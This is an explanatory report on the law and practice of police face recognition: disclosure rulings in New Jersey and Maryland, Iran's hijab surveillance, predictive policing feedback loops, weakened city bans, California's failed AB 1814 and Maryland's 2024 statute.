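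Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that prosecutors must identify the software, the database and the operator. They must also disclose how police ran the search, including the probe image, any edits and the photographs that matched. He wrote that a fair trial will require at least this much in most cases. Even the state's attorney general accepted that it was prudent to disclose basic information about a search.

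Defendants must show a particular need for the source code to get it. Miles's lawyer told the court that he didn't know how helpful the code would be. This requirement is probably sensible, since a jury would learn more about a doubtful match from the candidate list and the software's test results than from its code. A bigger problem for Miles may be that the State Police found no record of a search in his case. The court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if prosecutors fail to produce the information.

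### Maryland after Geiger

In February 2023 a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville, Maryland, of about $200 and punched the sales representative in the face. Police ran a face recognition search on a still from the security video, which led them to Craig Donnell Johnson, who is not related to the journalist. They watched his house, searched it and arrested him.

Prosecutors knew about the search that month but told the defence only a year later, eight days before the trial. They provided only a three-page email with the still, two photographs of Johnson and some information about him. They said he was the only result, and they couldn't name the software.

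The trial judge offered a postponement, but Johnson had already spent a year in jail and chose to go ahead. The victim, who had not identified him before the trial, identified him at trial and said she was 100% certain. The jury convicted him without hearing about the search.

An appeals court reversed the conviction in August 2025. Judge Nazarian (2025), in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, wrote that the search was the only way police had connected Johnson to the robbery, so it didn't matter that prosecutors never meant to mention it at trial. A postponement would have been pointless because prosecutors had nothing more to disclose. The opinion cites Khari Johnson's WIRED article about Alonzo Sawyer as evidence that face recognition searches go wrong.

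The judges relied on Maryland's discovery rules, which require prosecutors to hand over relevant material about an identification whether or not it helps the defence. Defendants can meet this test more easily than the one Lynch failed. The judges did not decide the *Brady* question, because prosecutors had disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether the search favoured the defendant. But the opinion does not bind other courts, and the defence had asked for a form of dismissal that generally lets prosecutors bring the charges again.

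Maryland had changed its law by then, but too late for Johnson's trial. Since October 2024, *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024) has required prosecutors to disclose whether police used face recognition, which systems and databases they searched, and every result "that led to further investigative action." Berman (2026) writes in *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* that prosecutors must do this even if the defence doesn't ask. Public reports for 2024 show 86 searches by six Maryland agencies, with 49 possible matches, but Berman doesn't say how many defendants learned of one.

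Because of the wording about further action, if detectives pursue one candidate out of ten, the section may not cover the other nine, the people Lynch wanted to see. New Jersey's ruling appears to cover them. In both states, defendants still depend on the police to keep a record of the search and tell prosecutors about it. In Johnson's case, the prosecution could not name the software even on appeal.

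## Government surveillance and the laws that limit it

Johnson's January 2023 article on Iran deals with a different danger from the mistaken arrests in Detroit and New Jersey. Iran's government said it would use face recognition to identify women who break the law requiring them to wear the hijab, or headscarf. More accurate software would increase this danger because it would find more of the women the government wanted to punish.

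### Iran's plan and the evidence of use

Iranian officials had described the plan to identify women who broke the headscarf law before WIRED's article appeared. Mohammad-Saleh Hashemi-Golpayegani, who headed the state body for promoting virtue and preventing vice, gave an interview shortly before police arrested Mahsa Amini over her headscarf in September 2022. He said the authorities would compare pictures from public cameras with the national identity database, and that women who broke the law could be fined. Amini died in custody, and protests spread across Iran. In October a member of parliament, Mousa Ghazanfarabadi, said cameras would reduce contact between citizens and the police. He also spoke of barring women who disobeyed from banks and public transport.

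These statements show what officials wanted, but WIRED had less evidence of what they were doing. According to VOA's *Iran may be using facial recognition technology to police hijab law* (2023), women reported arrests for hijab violations a day or two after protests where they had no contact with police. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reported in its summary of the article that Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at Oxford, had heard of women who received citations in the mail without having met an officer. The government had face scans to search in its identity database, built in 2015. WIRED named Tiandy, a Chinese surveillance company that had listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a customer, as a likely supplier.

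Police who arrest someone two days after a protest could have identified them through face recognition, an informer, a number plate or phone records. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that it was difficult to confirm how the authorities had identified any particular person. WIRED was also cautious, calling Iran "perhaps the first known instance" of a government using face recognition to impose a religious dress law on women.

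In March 2023 Kazemi and Mohajerin, writing for Filterwatch, a project that monitors Iran's control of the internet, gave reasons to doubt Iranian officials' claims about facial recognition. Nobody outside the government knew which software Iran had or how widely it was used, and there was evidence of simpler methods. Police had been texting drivers about improper hijab since at least 2019, and men with long hair reported getting the same texts, which suggests that the system wasn't recognising faces. During the protests, security forces posted pictures on pro-government channels and asked followers to name the people in them. The officials also had a motive to exaggerate, because talk of cameras let them present enforcement as less violent after Amini's death.

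Later investigations have shown that Iran had working face recognition well before Johnson's article, and that at least some of it was Russian. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, used leaked contracts to show that NtechLab, a Russian company, licensed its FindFace software to an Iranian firm in August 2019. A 2021 contract covered live identification from 200 cameras, and an internal document confirmed that two security agencies used the software. In a promotional video from the same year, FindFace circles the faces of passengers at a Tehran metro station and estimates their age, gender and emotions.

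The contracts do not show that anyone used FindFace to enforce the hijab law. The reporters also could not verify its use in the crackdown on the January 2026 protests. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who read the documents, assumes it was running then because the government needed every resource it had.

The best evidence on hijab enforcement mostly concerns tools other than facial recognition. UN investigators obtained a copy of Nazer, a phone app that police and approved volunteers use to report the number plates of cars carrying unveiled women. The app then triggers a text message to the car's owner, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). The report's closest link to Johnson's subject is face recognition software that the authorities "reportedly" installed at the gate of a Tehran university in April 2024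 to check women students' hijabs.

Police in Isfahan watched street cameras and texted the locations of unveiled women to agents nearby, according to Filterwatch's *A Battlefield Named Isfahan* (2025). The agents carried devices that imitate a phone mast and record the identifying number of each SIM card in range, or readers that take a national ID number from a card less than a metre away. Phone companies and government databases then matched the number to a name. One woman got a warning less than 15 minutes after walking into the main square with her scarf around her neck. A man who had lent his ID card to his sister got a message an hour later telling him to make sure she corrected her dress.

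Filterwatch interviewed nearly twenty people, including some who worked for organisations involved in the operation. The local official in charge confirmed 97,500 warnings but denied using Isfahan's cameras. If the cameras could reliably identify a woman from her face, police would have had little reason to send someone to read her phone. Face recognition may have been used elsewhere, though. Blout, a historian of Iranian media, wrote in 2025 that experts still disagreed about its use in the 2022 protests but that it had clearly spread since.

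Identifying women who break the hijab rules has proved easier than making them comply. Blout reports that the authorities said they sent a million texts and confiscated 2,000 cars in three months of 2023, but that women still went without the hijab in unprecedented numbers and officials hesitated to make mass arrests because they feared another uprising. A harsher hijab law was still waiting for the president's signature in March 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), though the older rules remained in force.

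Accounts from later in 2026 disagree. In *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, Kaviani writes that patrols have largely vanished and uncovered hair is commonplace, but calls the change uneven. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* cited a BBC Persian report that the morality police had returned. A month later, AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) reported that the authorities had eased enforcement under pressure from war and a weak economy.

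### How predictive policing can feed on itself

Several US cities that banned police use of face recognition also banned predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. The most common kind forecasts places. In a pilot that began in Santa Cruz, California, in 2011, software divided parts of the city into blocks 500 feet on each side and used past and current crime records to pick the blocks where crime was most likely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants governments to ban predictive policing, says such programs may also use the time of day, the season and the weather.

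Police records show only the crimes that police know about, which depend partly on where they look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts have the same amount of crime and residents of each report 20 offences a week. District A starts with 110 offences on record and district B with 100, because police used to patrol A more. The software sends an extra patrol to the district with more recorded offences. That patrol finds ten offences a week that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession. After ten weeks, A has 410 recorded offences and B has 300. The gap has grown from 10 to 110 although both districts have the same amount of crime, and the software will keep sending the extra patrol to A.

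The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation, ran a predictive policing algorithm on recorded drug crimes in Oakland, California, to see where it would send officers. The algorithm selected low-income communities of color almost exclusively, but public health and census data showed that drug use was distributed quite differently.

Drug crime is close to the worst case, however, because police find much of it themselves. The feedback loop should be weaker for burglary or car theft, where the record usually starts with a victim's call. The Santa Cruz software relied on victim reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*. Using victim reports reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people in some neighbourhoods are more willing to call the police than people in others.

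Brian MacDonald, the chief executive of PredPol, which made the software, argued that officers without a forecast rely on their own judgement, which may also be biased. This is a reasonable point, so the software should be compared with how officers would do without it. The evidence for that comparison was poor. Some studies found that predictive policing reduced crime, and others found a negligible effect. An inspector general in Los Angeles couldn't determine whether the city's program had helped.

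Forecasts about people can do more direct harm. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's program flagged a 15-year-old who had been arrested for stealing bicycles, and officers went to his home 21 times in five months. On such visits, officers also found minor offences that would have gone unnoticed in other households, and they fined one mother $2,500 after seeing chickens in her backyard. Each new offence could raise the family's apparent risk.

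Santa Cruz stopped using PredPol's predictive policing software in 2017 and banned both predictive policing and face recognition in June 2020. Its police chief, Andy Mills, said the forecasts could have helped officers solve problems with residents, but the department had used them only for enforcement. PredPol supported the ban. The ordinance lets the council approve software after finding that it cannot perpetuate bias, and PredPol believed its product would qualify.

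Oakland, which had already banned face recognition, also banned predictive policing early in 2021. EFF reports that the city also banned technology that identifies people at a distance by their voice or the way they walk. Oakland's police need the city council's permission before they acquire any other surveillance technology, so the council has control over new products that the bans don't cover.

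### Three kinds of rule

A ban on facial recognition stops the search itself, so it prevents accurate matches as well as false ones, whether police are looking for a murderer or for everyone who attended a protest.

Some rules let police run facial recognition searches only for certain purposes. Detroit's settlement, for instance, would have ruled out a search in Robert Williams's shoplifting case. Such rules can also forbid live surveillance of crowds, but they don't protect someone whom the software wrongly connects to a murder.

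A corroboration requirement limits what police can do with a facial recognition match, but not whom they can search for. It is meant to prevent wrongful arrests, so it would not protect a protester whom the software identified correctly. Even its value against wrongful arrests depends on what counts as corroboration.

### How the city bans weakened

San Francisco became the first major US city to ban police face recognition in 2019. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the city's police had got around the restrictions by asking forces in neighbouring cities to run searches for them. By then the city had passed a ballot measure, Proposition E. The measure allows face recognition searches on pictures from police cameras and drones, according to an analysis by the city attorney, David Chiu, reported by The Markup.

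New Orleans seemed to have closed the first of these gaps. For years the city had denied using face recognition. In late 2020 a local newsroom revealed that the state police and the FBI had been running searches for city detectives, and emails later showed the detectives had a formal system for sending requests to the state. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known. A month after the newsroom's report, the city council voted 6 to 1 to ban the use of the technology and of any information derived from it. The city could still use evidence from someone else's search, but only if no city official had requested or known about it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

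The first draft would have required approval, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, but the council dropped that requirement. Without reports, the council and the public had no routine way to find out whether police were obeying the ban. In 2022, the council relaxed the ban to let police request searches in violent crime cases.

In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had received automated alerts from live cameras for two years. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU, quoted by FlowingData, called this the first known widespread effort by police in a major US city to identify people in live feeds and arrest them immediately.

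An ordinary facial recognition search starts with a crime and one probe image, while a live system compares every passing face with a watchlist. If cameras capture 100,000 faces a day and the watchlist has 250 people on it, the system makes 25 million comparisons a day. If two strangers falsely match once in a million comparisons, it would produce about 25 false alerts a day. Because the person is walking away, officers also have less time to check an alert than a detective has to check a lead.

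San Francisco's ban probably still reduced the number of searches, because police had to ask another force to run each one instead of using their own software. But a city can only bind its own officials, and its police can usually find a neighbouring force, a state agency or a company that is free to search.

### The fight over California's AB 1814

A state law can also apply to neighbouring police forces. In 2024 Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat in the California Assembly, proposed Assembly Bill 1814, which would have barred police from using a face recognition match as the sole reason for a search, an arrest or a warrant. Johnson covered the dispute for CalMatters.

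Ting argued that California police could do whatever they liked with face recognition because no state law gave any guidance. He had earlier won a ban on its use with body camera footage, but legislators made it temporary and it ended in January 2023. He called the new bill "a good first step" that would leave cities free to pass their own bans. Police chiefs supported the bill and said the technology would matter when California hosted the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. Chesa Boudin, the former San Francisco district attorney, reacted badly to the bill at first but later saw it as an important first step.

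Williams, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks opposed the bill. Williams said Detroit police had done exactly what it would require and had arrested him anyway. EFF explained that this could happen because the bill would let a photo lineup based on the match count as the additional evidence. The bill's rule was weaker than the one Detroit had just accepted in its settlement with Williams.

The bill's opponents also thought it would encourage more searches. It expressly allowed police to use other organisations' databases, which could include Clearview AI's, although major California police departments had pledged not to use that company. It would also have let police search state photo records, such as driver's licence pictures. In *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, written for the ACLU of Northern California, Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) argued that the bill's focus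 on false arrests implied that all other uses were safe. They considered even perfectly accurate face recognition undemocratic because it lets a government track people's political activity.

Cramer-Mowder and Cagle also say that almost all the known wrongful arrests happened in places with exactly the requirement Ting proposed. This is probably too strong, because Williams's own lawsuit alleged that Detroit had no face recognition policy when police ran the search. A state law also carries more weight than a warning printed on a search result, as a judge can apply the law when an officer asks for a warrant. But Williams's main objection still holds, since the detectives in his case and Oliver's could have presented the lineup to the judge as corroboration.

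Whether a weak law would have been better than none depends mainly on how it would have affected the number of searches. If police were already searching as much as they wanted, the bill would have prevented at least the arrests based on a match alone. If legal uncertainty was holding them back, the bill could have led to more searches and more mistakes. Neither side had good figures on this.

AB 1814 passed the Assembly without opposition, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in June. It died in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August, the third such bill to fail in five years. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle took this as proof that Californians reject any law that authorizes the technology, but a bill's death in one committee is weak evidence of public opinion. The bill's failure left California police without the statewide rule Ting wanted or the ban the three men wanted.

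### Maryland's law

Maryland, where police had wrongly arrested Alonzo Sawyer, passed a law in 2024 that limits police use of facial recognition and requires corroboration. The governor approved one of two companion bills on 16 May, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), and the law took effect that October. Conduit Street's *New Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reported that the state's associations of police chiefs and sheriffs supported the legislation.

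The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182* restricts the crimes for which police may use face recognition and prohibits live identification. A match cannot be the sole basis for positively identifying someone or for probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for an arrest. Police must support it with "additional, independently obtained evidence". They may cite a match when they apply for a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence at trial. The law also requires training, audits and reports, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024). New Orleans dropped this kind of oversight.

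The word "independently" makes Maryland's rule stronger than California's bill. A witness's pick is hard to call independent if the lineup exists only because of the match. Still, Detroit's settlement explicitly rules out that combination of match and lineup, whereas in Maryland a judge may have to decide what "independently" means. This could go wrong in a case like Sawyer's, where police might have called his former parole officer's identification independent because the officer knew him, even though the match had led them to the officer.

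The Security Industry Association, a trade group that had supported AB 1814, expressed the industry's view of Maryland's law in the title of *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Companies can accept rules like Maryland's more easily than a ban because the rules let police keep buying the software.

### The position in 2026

In 2026, people's protection still depended on where police arrested them. Maryland had its statute and Detroit had its settlement. The November ruling in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case relied on the Constitution, which applies nationwide, but judges outside that Kentucky court don't have to follow the ruling.

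Johnson has continued to cover surveillance in California, where disputes now extend well beyond facial recognition. He reports that the legislature has failed several times since 2022 to regulate technology that automatically tracks vehicles, even as examples of abuse have mounted. He has also covered a plan to share California driver's licence information with a national database. Advocates say the plan would put at risk a million unauthorised immigrants who hold licences, and state lawmakers held up its funding because they feared it could lead to deportations.
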